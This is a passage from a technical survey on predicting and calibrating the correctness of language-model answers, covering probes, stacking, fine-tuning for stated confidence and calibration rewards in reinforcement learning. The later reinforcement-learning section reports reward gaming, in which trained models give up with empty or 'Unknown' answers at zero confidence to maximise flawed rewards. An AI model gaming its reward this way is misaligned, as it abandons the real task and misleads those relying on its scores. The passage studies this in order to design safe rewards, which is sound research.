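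Training one predictor on the outputs of others is called stacking, and it is prone to leakage. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small training set of answers almost perfectly unless the penalty on large weights is strong. A combiner trained on the probe's scores for those same answers will give the probe nearly all the weight, even though the probe is much less accurate on new answers.

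Out-of-fold scores prevent this. The builder splits the questions into five parts, trains a probe on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every answer has a score from a probe that did not train on its question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* scores its probes this way. All answers to a question must stay in the same part. The builder trains the combiner on the out-of-fold scores, then trains a final probe on all the data for actual use.

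### A tunable ensemble of scorers

Bouchard and Chauhan's ensemble is a weighted average of scores, with no negative weights. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and generated an answer and 15 more samples for each question. They computed ten scores for Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers: six measures of agreement between samples, two based on token probabilities, and two from language models acting as judges. The ensemble did not include a probe. The next table gives F1 scores, with thresholds and weights tuned on other questions from the same dataset.

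| Dataset | Best sampling measure | Best token-probability measure | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Natural Questions (open) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| ARC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The ensemble clearly beats the best sampling measure only on GSM8K, and their averages are almost the same. However, the best measure is chosen for each dataset after seeing the results, which a builder couldn't do in advance. The ensemble mainly helps by avoiding a bad choice of measure.

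Bouchard and Chauhan also tried combining the scores with logistic regression, but most of the individual scores outperformed it. This is surprising, because a regression could put all its weight on the best score. Anyone building a combiner should therefore compare it with its best single signal and with a plain average.

### What happens on new domains

No published study appears to have trained a predictor that combines all three signals on some domains and tested it on others. The closest early example is Kamath, Jia and Liang's seven-feature classifier, which used neither activations nor repeated samples. The best evidence comes from experiments that test the signals separately on new data.

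Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested whether probes and P(True) could predict if a model's program would pass its tests. They changed either the programming language (Python, C++ or Java) or the benchmark. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, which contains programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives AUROC.

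| Model | Change | Probe, familiar data | Probe, new data | P(True), new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Language | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Language | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| gpt-oss-20b | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.815 |
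| gpt-oss-20b | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.649 | 0.690 | 0.721 |

On familiar data the probe scored 0.07 higher than P(True) on average, but on new data it scored 0.03 lower. P(True) fits only a temperature to the training data, so it has little to overfit. Each probe was trained on only one language or benchmark, and training on several together might have reduced its losses on new data. Campos and colleagues also tested agreement among samples as a predictor of which problems a model would solve, and found no consistent advantage over methods that need a single pass.

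Stated confidence can be less stable than P(True) was here. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared it with a probe on a model that forecasts news events. The probe's ECE rose from 0.044 on familiar questions to 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports, while the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.093 to 0.178. On questions from Al Jazeera, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.59.

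These results suggest a change to the stacking procedure. With ordinary out-of-fold scores, the combiner learns how good the probe is on new questions from familiar datasets, which overstates how good it will be on a new domain. The language change for gpt-oss shows the possible cost. In the normal model used earlier, the familiar AUROCs of 0.859 for the probe and 0.696 for P(True) correspond to gaps of d = 1.52 and 0.73. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weights are proportional to

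probe: 1.52 − 0.5 × 0.73 = 1.16

P(True): 0.73 − 0.5 × 1.52 = −0.03

The combiner would give P(True) almost no weight. In the new language, both signals have an AUROC of 0.69. The combiner would also have an AUROC of 0.69 there, while weighting the signals equally would give 0.72. The correlation between the signals is an assumption, since the study didn't combine them.

The remedy is to use whole datasets as folds, scoring each source dataset with a probe trained on the others. The combiner then learns from probe scores that are about as good as those it would likely receive on a new domain. To test on a held-out dataset, the builder must train both the probe and the combiner without it.

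In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict a question's semantic entropy from the activations for a single answer. This method needs repeated sampling only to build the training set, which avoids a five- to tenfold increase in computation every time the predictor runs. On data from a new distribution, these probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness labels. Kossen and colleagues suggest that correctness probes may learn what distinguishes correct answers in one dataset, whereas uncertainty may be a more general state of the model.

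Semantic entropy probes were less accurate than sampling, and their training target can't distinguish a repeated mistake from a right answer. The same problem with repeated mistakes may also help explain why the models in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* learned more from a probe than from sampling. On unfamiliar questions, learning from the probe gave a Brier score of 0.166, against 0.222 for sampling, and most of that gap came from questions the model never got right.

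The evidence for combining signals is stronger on familiar data than on new domains, though the gains on familiar data are often small. On new domains, the best argument for combining is that a signal with little or no training can limit the damage when a probe fails. This is a good reason to include P(True), but it doesn't show that a combination will outperform its best single signal.

### Which signal to add first

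A builder who has activations and graded answers from several datasets should start with a pooled probe, then add P(True) or token probabilities. Both take very little extra compute, and they may still rank answers usefully if the probe does badly on a new domain. Repeated sampling should come later, because it takes far more compute and a good probe may already provide most of its benefit. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, by Han, Band and colleagues, reports that probes using a single sample performed about as well on long texts as methods that need many samples.

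If a company sells access to a model but hides its activations and probabilities, repeated sampling is the better method to try first. Stated confidence is cheap enough to try as well, using one fixed prompt and checking the results on a few hundred graded answers. If other models of similar ability are available, drawing some of the samples from them can expose mistakes that the target model repeats.

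Extra samples are most likely to change a decision when an answer's score is close to the acceptance threshold. Suppose a triage system handles 1,000 answers a day and has enough compute for 2,000 extra samples. Drawing two for every answer would give a very coarse measure of agreement. With the same compute, the system could draw five for each of the 400 answers closest to the threshold. This would still miss wrong answers that score far above the threshold, so the builder should have people check a random few of the answers in that range.

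The six-dataset plan can show whether repeated sampling is worth paying for. The builder holds out each dataset in turn and compares the probe alone, the probe with P(True), and the probe with both P(True) and sampling. This test can reuse the samples already collected for soft labels, but every answer scored in use will need new ones. If adding sampling raises AUROC by 0.03 on familiar questions but not at all on held-out datasets, the money is better spent on grading another source dataset.

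## Fine-tuning a language model on varied graded answers

Fine-tuning can teach a language model new ways to compare a question with a proposed answer, which training a probe on a frozen model can't do. Because fine-tuning adjusts far more weights, the model can also memorize more about its source datasets. The main experiment on fine-tuning with varied data is in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024).

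### The procedure

1. The target model answers questions from the source datasets, always choosing the most likely next token.
2. A grader labels each answer. Kapoor and colleagues compared letters on multiple-choice questions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade open answers. On five exam subjects, the accuracy that this grader reported differed from human grading by 8.7 percentage points on average. A rule that looked for the reference inside the answer was off by 16.8 points, and GPT-4 by 4.5.
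3. The builder appends a question asking whether the answer is correct, with the options "i" for no and "ii" for yes.
4. Training adjusts low-rank adapters so that the model gives more probability to the right option.
5. A penalty discourages the adapted model from drifting away from the original.
6. The builder rescales the resulting probabilities on graded examples held back from training.

For each example, steps 4 and 5 together minimize

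−log P(right option) + κ × JSD(p, q)

where p is the original model's distribution over the next token in the answer, q is the adapted model's, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

The penalty is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a shift to 0.8 and 0.2 adds about 0.01 to the penalty, and a shift to 0.5 and 0.5 adds about 0.10. Averaged over six models, the penalty reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%. AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%, so the penalty mainly improves calibration.

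The last step divides the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" by a temperature T:

confidence = σ[(z_yes − z_no)/T]

When the difference is 3, the confidence is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. Kapoor and colleagues chose T on 2,000 examples from the training mixture, so this value corrects overconfidence on familiar datasets and may be wrong for a new one.

The original model, without the adapters, still writes the answers, so their grades remain valid, unlike in methods that train the answer itself. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo, 2024) used a loss that makes the model less certain wherever it predicts the wrong next token. On CoQA, this raised the AUROC of Llama 2 7B's perplexity from 0.63 to 0.74, compared with 0.66 after Kapoor's procedure. But that comparison used token probabilities and entropies,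 not the model's answers to the yes-or-no question that Kapoor's procedure trains it to answer.

### Three predictors trained on 16 datasets

Kapoor and colleagues used three models from 2023 (Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B) and the chat version of each. They drew about 20,000 graded examples from 16 datasets of science questions, commonsense puzzles, reading comprehension, logical inference and maths problems. The main test was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, both in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open form without the options. MMLU was not among the 16 datasets, but several of those also consist of science exam questions, so this is more a test on a withheld dataset than on a withheld family of datasets.

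They compared a small neural network on the frozen model's last layer, the same network with adapters added to the model, and adapters combined with the written yes-or-no question. On multiple-choice questions, the small network on the frozen model alone beat methods that involve no training. On open-ended questions, good results required adapters, and adding the written question improved them further.

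A better probe may narrow the gap between the probe and the adapters. The probe in this comparison used only the last layer, and middle layers often work better. One fine-tuning run took one to three GPU-days, whereas fitting a linear probe to stored activations can take minutes.

Training sets ranged from 200 to 20,000 labeled examples, and about 1,000 were enough for fine-tuning to beat the simpler baselines on open MMLU. More examples kept improving both ranking and calibration, but the gains became smaller after about 5,000.

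This experiment varied the number of examples, not the number of datasets, so it doesn't show how well 1,000 examples from a single dataset would work. If the smaller sets came evenly from all 16 sources, 1,000 examples would still include about 60 from each. That would fit the 49-dataset study, in which a few examples per dataset were enough.

### New subjects, formats and code

The training mixture contained almost no social science, yet the fine-tuned predictors did about as well on MMLU's social-science subjects as on the others. This is encouraging, but it is a limited test of transfer because exam questions in economics look much like those in biology.

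In a harder test, Kapoor and colleagues trained predictors on multiple-choice answers and tested them on open ones, then did the reverse. Adapters with the written question did almost as well on the other format as on their own. Going from multiple choice to open answers was more difficult, and the frozen probe failed at it. The adapted model trained on multiple choice did better on open answers than the probe trained on open answers.

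They also tried code, which was absent from the training data. The models wrote Python solutions to 62 easy programming problems, and automated tests checked the solutions.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, untrained P(True) | AUROC, fine-tuned | ECE, untrained P(True) | ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
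| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 |

Ranking improved for all three models, but the Llama figure depends on just two correct programs. Calibration improved for only one model. Llama solved 3% of the problems, so an ECE of 0.464 means its average confidence was about 50%. Anyone using such scores as probabilities would first have to correct for the new base rate of correct answers.

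The fine-tuned predictors gave lower confidence than untrained P(True) did on questions with no known answer, even though they were trained on questions with answers.

### How much the question's topic explains

Kapoor and colleagues measured how well a predictor can do without judging answers. They kept the questions and correctness labels in the training data but replaced every answer with a wrong option. Even questions labelled "correct" now came with wrong answers, so the predictor could only learn useful patterns linking the questions to the labels.

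The predictor trained on swapped answers did about as well as the frozen probe but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers, so fine-tuning on real answers also taught the model something about whether an answer fits its question. The swapped answers were distracting noise, and a predictor given only the question might have done a little better, so the experiment may understate how much of the performance topic explains.

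Classifiers trained on general-purpose text embeddings matched the frozen probe without access to the target model's activations, so the probe may have learned little beyond topic and wording, at least in this experiment. The fine-tuned predictors also worked on other models' answers, which makes it less likely that they relied on information found only in the target model.

### Confidence that the model writes out

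The procedure above reads the confidence from the probability of one token. Developers can also train a model to state its confidence, but this is less direct because the training text must contain a particular number, and a grade only marks an answer as right or wrong.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced this kind of training in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They had GPT-3 answer arithmetic questions and grouped them by operation and number of digits. The target for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on the question's group. If GPT-3 got 30% of two-digit multiplications right, every answer in that group had the target "30%", including a correct answer to 10 × 10.

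They trained on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and tested on two other sets. One had questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and the other had multiplication and division problems. The table gives Brier scores.

| Form of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Written number, trained | 0.220 | 0.155 |
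| Probability of "true", trained | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Constant guess based on the training data | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The constant guess did badly on the first set mainly because GPT-3 was right much more often there than in training. A constant equal to GPT-3's actual accuracy on each set would have scored about 0.244 on the first and 0.146 on the second. The written number beat this constant on the first set but not on the second, where both kinds of token probability did much better. Neither form of confidence was better on both sets.

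Accuracy over a group of questions is a crude target, and later studies use a separate one for each question. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled ten answers per question and counted how many matched the most common one. They then looked up how often the most common answer was right at that level of agreement, and used that accuracy as the target. On the hard exam questions of MMLU-Pro, for example, agreement of 8 out of 10 might give a target of only about 0.35. When they instead trained GPT-4.1-mini to state the raw agreement, ECE was 0.23 to 0.40 rather than 0.04 to 0.08, while AUROC hardly changed.

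Another solution is to choose a loss that needs no target number. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let the model spread its probability over the numbers from 0 to 100 and minimized

Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

where qᵢ is the probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with any squared error, the expected loss is lowest when the model writes the number closest to the answer's true chance of being right. If that chance is 2/3, the model should write 67.

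Li and colleagues trained only on HotpotQA and tested on four other datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.039 on TriviaQA and from 0.377 to 0.196 on TruthfulQA, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA. For Qwen2.5 7B, ECE stayed at 0.13 on GSM8K. The method also raised AUROC. Training on a hard dataset could lower ECE elsewhere just by teaching an overconfident model to write smaller numbers, but uniformly smaller numbers wouldn't raise AUROC.

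### One source dataset or three

Steyvers and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of varied fine-tuning data. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence, training on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, TriviaQA, or all three. These are the AUROC scores for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Test dataset | Before training | Trained on this dataset | Trained on one other dataset | Trained on all three |
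|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.86 |

One model trained on the mixture did as well as three specialized ones, so the datasets didn't interfere with each other. The mixture included the test dataset, so the last column isn't evidence of transfer.

To test transfer, they evaluated the mixture on three further datasets: TruthfulQA, medical cases (MetaMedQA) and legal questions (LegalBench). They also tried more varied training, in which the model learned both to state its confidence and to say which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

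| AUROC on new data | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, before training | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, three datasets | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, three datasets plus comparisons | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three datasets | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three datasets plus comparisons | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

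Steyvers and colleagues conclude that transfer improves with several training domains, but their results for stated confidence support this only weakly. GPT-4.1-mini gained an average of 0.05 on new datasets after training on three sources, and the same average when it was trained on one source and tested on another. For Llama, the averages were 0.07 and 0.04, respectively. The two averages come from different test sets, and the three-source mixture had 4,800 examples while each single source had 800 or 2,000. The evidence for variety is stronger in the comparison task, where GPT-4.1-mini's training on a single source transferred little to another.

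Adding comparisons raised the average AUROC by about 0.03 for both models, though Llama got worse on TruthfulQA. The comparisons also added thousands of training examples, so the gain may not come from variety alone.

Calibration on TruthfulQA worsened, with ECE rising from 0.10 to 0.18 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.08 to 0.18 for Llama. A likely cause is a difference in base rates. The researchers had removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed, which left GPT-4.1-mini with an accuracy of 21% to 49% on test questions selected in the same way, compared with about 80% on TruthfulQA.

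Mixing training datasets has a similar limit for probes. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. These probes were often the best or second best on the related datasets SimpleQA and MATH, but a probe trained on a single dataset sometimes did better on MMLU and on GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

A larger mixture requires more labels, but most of them can be made without reference answers. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) pooled about 568,000 questions from five factual datasets. They first trained adapters to predict, from the question alone, how often 20 sampled answers would agree with the model's main answer. They then trained on the model's true success rates for only 1,000 questions and reached about 98% of the performance they got from labelling every question. On MMLU, which was not in the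 training data, the two-stage method also beat training on correctness labels alone.

The method reduces the number of labels needed but not the compute, because sampling 20 answers per question produces more than 11 million answers for each target model. The five training datasets and the five that Ni and colleagues held out all test factual recall, so most of their transfer results concern new datasets of the same kind.

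### A training set without low confidence

The choice of examples can matter more than their number. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fixed a plan in advance for training Gemma 3 4B to state how consistent its answers were. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the target confidence depended on how many answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The target therefore measures accuracy against an answer key, not just agreement among the answers, as the paper's title suggests.

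Under the plan, training used only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn from false statements. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target near 95%, so the model had almost no examples of when to be unsure. The experiment failed, with AUROC on new trivia questions falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and the model stating very high confidence 98% of the time.

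Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, which was not planned, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence values stayed at 0.501, so learning the format alone didn't produce the gain. The model trained on the unshuffled values wrote only two confidence values in practice, 95% and 5%. Answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time and answers marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time, which gives an ECE of about 0.18.

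A linear probe would have been a better choice here. A probe fitted to the model's activations before fine-tuning, on the same 2,000 questions, had an AUROC of 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 at a middle one. It also didn't change the model's answers, whereas fine-tuning lowered trivia accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%. Learning from wrong answers was probably not the main cause of that drop, because accuracy fell as much with the filter.

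The rescued model's AUROC on MMLU rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Its accuracy there also rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which training on trivia can't easily explain. The model had changed how it wrote its answers, and Cacioli had to use a different program to read them, so the MMLU results need repeating.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports a compromise between the two training sets. Its method trains the model's reasoning and answers on correct responses only, but trains its confidence on all responses. Limiting the confidence training to correct responses made calibration worse, as in the failed plan.

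Even ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't train a model to judge whether answers are correct, can damage calibration when the model already knows most of the training data. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) trained Llama 3 8B to answer science questions and varied the share that the model already knew. As that share grew, calibration worsened on the training dataset and on two others. The model's confidence kept rising after its accuracy had levelled off. Removing known questions doesn't reliably fix the problem, since leaving out a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

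### A detector trained on mathematics, then on code

Filling a known gap in the data has a much clearer effect. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen3 models to give every token in a solution an error score. Four language models marked the mistakes in GPT-4o-mini's maths solutions, and a weighted average of their marks was the training target. Stronger models marked the test solutions.

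The 8-billion-parameter detector was worse at finding errors in code than in maths when it was trained only on maths. The researchers then added code and solutions by a second model to the training data and retrained it. The first two columns of scores show token-level F1, out of 100, on GPT-4o-mini's faulty solutions. The last two show the share of tokens that the detector wrongly flagged in GPT-4o-mini's correct solutions.

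| Test dataset | F1, maths only | F1, maths and code | Wrongly flagged, maths only | Wrongly flagged, maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| CodeElo | 49.4 | 73.6 | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.3 | 70.2 | 1.3% | 6.5% |

The added data greatly improved error detection in code without worsening it in mathematics. Some of the gain may come from flagging code as wrong more often, since false alarms also increased. Min and colleagues also tried training separate detectors and merging their weights, which would avoid retraining whenever new data arrives. Every merging method gave a lower F1 than training on the mixed data on all three datasets, and F1 on mathematics fell to between 41 and 50.

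The code in the training mixture came from a different dataset than the test problems, so the detector didn't simply memorize them, but code was no longer a new domain for it. These results support collecting training data from any domain where the predictor will be used. They don't show that training on both maths and code prepares a detector for a different domain such as law. The scores also locate errors within a solution, so turning them into the probability that the final answer is right would take a further step.

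### The comparison still to run

No published fine-tuning study appears to have varied the number of source datasets while keeping the number of graded examples fixed. The six-dataset plan allows this comparison. With mathematics held out, the builder fine-tunes four predictors, each on 8,000 examples from a different one of the four remaining datasets, and a fifth on 2,000 examples from each of the four. Repeating this for the other two families makes 15 runs. At one to three GPU-days each, the runs take 15 to 45 GPU-days for one target model, or less if 4,000 examples are enough.

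Each run should include a probe and a text-only classifier trained on the same examples. If training on the mixture beats training on the average single source by 0.05 on held-out families for the fine-tuned model but not for the probe, varied data and fine-tuning are worth paying for together. If both improve equally, the builder can keep the probe and spend the fine-tuning money on another dataset.

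## Reinforcement learning with rewards for calibration

Reinforcement learning can train a model's stated confidence without the target numbers that supervised training needs in its text, because it requires only a way to score the model's responses. The model generates several responses to a question, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. This process usually trains the answers as well as the confidence, so a badly chosen reward can damage both.

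### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

The standard reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is always the better choice. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so training does nothing to make it accurate.

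In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA questions. Its accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When asked for its confidence after training, the model nearly always gave a number between 0.9 and 1, and the AUROC of these scores was 0.50. On six datasets absent from training, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### A reward for honest confidence

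Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the stated confidence q from the usual reward. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

A right answer therefore earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p, so for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of p. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.25 when the model states 0.5 and 0.09 when it states 0.9. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

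However, the incentive to answer well is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under the standard reward, each adds 0.1. In practice, the weaker incentive did little harm to accuracy. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, reached 62.1% on HotpotQA, against 63.0% for the standard reward, and 72.7% against 72.9% when they trained on maths problems.

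### Gaming the reward

The log score also favors honest probabilities when used alone, but adding it to a reward for correctness can go wrong:

R = y + y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)

An honest model with a 50% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which gets a reward of 0. The same is true of every question where the model's chance of success is below about 65%. Squared error causes the same problem if its weight is doubled. An honest model's expected reward is then p(2p − 1), where p is its chance of success, so a deliberately wrong answer gets more reward when p is below 50%.

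Without a reward for correctness, a model always earns at least as much reward by giving up as by trying to answer correctly. Damani and colleagues tested this by training a model on the squared error alone. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell to 0% and its ECE to 0.00.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that determine which rewards are safe. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one.

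1. f never falls as q rises, and g′(q) = −f′(q) × q/(1 − q). This makes honesty optimal, because the expected reward pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q) then has its maximum at q = p.
2. As q approaches zero, f is at least as large as g. In other words, a right answer with almost no confidence must pay at least as much as a wrong one.

The second condition is enough to rule out giving up because an honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). As p increases, f never falls and g never rises, so if this rate is at least zero at p = 0, it never becomes negative. The squared-error reward meets the condition because f(0) = g(0) = 0. Doubling the weight on the squared error makes f(0) = −1, and with the log score f(p) falls without limit as p approaches 0, so neither of those rewards meets the condition.

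### Gaming on real datasets

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with these rewards on four datasets. One was a version of HotpotQA with two of the source passages removed at random, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. The table gives accuracy on test questions from the training dataset. The hybrid reward in the last row is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and it satisfies both conditions.

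| Reward | Reduced HotpotQA, easy | Reduced HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | Big-Math, hard | Full HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% | 65.7% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 64.7% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 65.1% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% | 65.0% |
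| Hybrid | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% | 64.4% |

The two unsafe rewards made accuracy collapse on DeepMath. On the reduced HotpotQA, accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy hardly changed on the full HotpotQA, so testing only on that dataset would not have revealed the problem.

This may explain why Damani and colleagues found no gaming when they tried the log score on HotpotQA. They trained with some relevant paragraphs missing but measured HotpotQA accuracy with all of them present, where a model has the least reason to give up. (In a toy task about predicting random draws, their log-score model did give up on nearly every question.)

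On DeepMath, training with the hybrid reward led to accuracy 20 percentage points lower than training with the correctness reward, even though the hybrid never makes giving up the better choice. One possible reason is that it gives little reward for trying. If a model has a 30% chance of success and reports this chance honestly, the expected reward is 0.05 under the hybrid and 0.09 under the squared-error reward. Reducing the weight on the log score worked better. With a weight of about 0.19, giving up is the better choice only when the chance of success is below about 1%, and accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness reward on all four datasets.

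### Rewards that lean one way

A model rarely learns to state its exact chance of success, so it also matters how much reward it loses for being slightly wrong. The table compares the expected reward lost by stating 0.7 and by stating 0.3 when the true probability is 0.5, under three safe rewards from Tan and colleagues.

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.7 | Loss from stating 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
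| Correctness minus squared error | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |

All three rewards are highest for an honest answer, but the first penalizes overconfidence less and the hybrid penalizes it more. During training, the average confidence of three small models generally shifted in the expected direction, except for Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. A builder may want a model that leans toward underconfidence for triage, but recalibration can make the same adjustment without retraining the model.

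### Penalties for errors and the option to abstain

Another approach lets the model abstain and penalizes errors. Kalai and colleagues proposed a scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence the user requires. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 if that chance is 80% and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 if it is 70%.

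Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first put the confidence threshold t in the prompt and varied it during training. This failed because the model refused about equally often at every t, and too often even at t = 0. They then had the model state its confidence q and applied a rule to it, answering if q is at least t and abstaining otherwise.

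To get a single reward from this scheme, they rescaled it so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 2t − 1, then averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1. Under the rule, the model answers when t is at most q, which contributes q if the answer is right and −q if it is wrong. The model abstains when t is above q, which contributes the integral of 2t − 1 from q to 1, or q − q². The totals are 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

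Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, a reward is safe if and only if it is a weighted average of Kalai's scheme over thresholds. A developer who cares mostly about decisions near 95% confidence could therefore put more weight on thresholds near 0.95.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This model only had to learn whether its chance of being right was above or below one half, so it learned much less about that chance than a model trained with RLCR. When they later asked it for its confidence on HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

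### Transfer from HotpotQA and from maths

Damani and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5-7B model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the HotpotQA questions and one relevant paragraph from another third. They tested the HotpotQA model on TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA, GPQA, GSM8K and MATH-500. They tested the maths model on the same datasets, but with HotpotQA in place of GSM8K and MATH-500.

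They also trained separate classifiers, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. The table gives averages over the held-out datasets. The ranges cover two classifiers trained with different losses.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
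| HotpotQA | Correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward, separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.58–0.60 | 0.24–0.33 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | Before training | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Big-Math | Correctness reward | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
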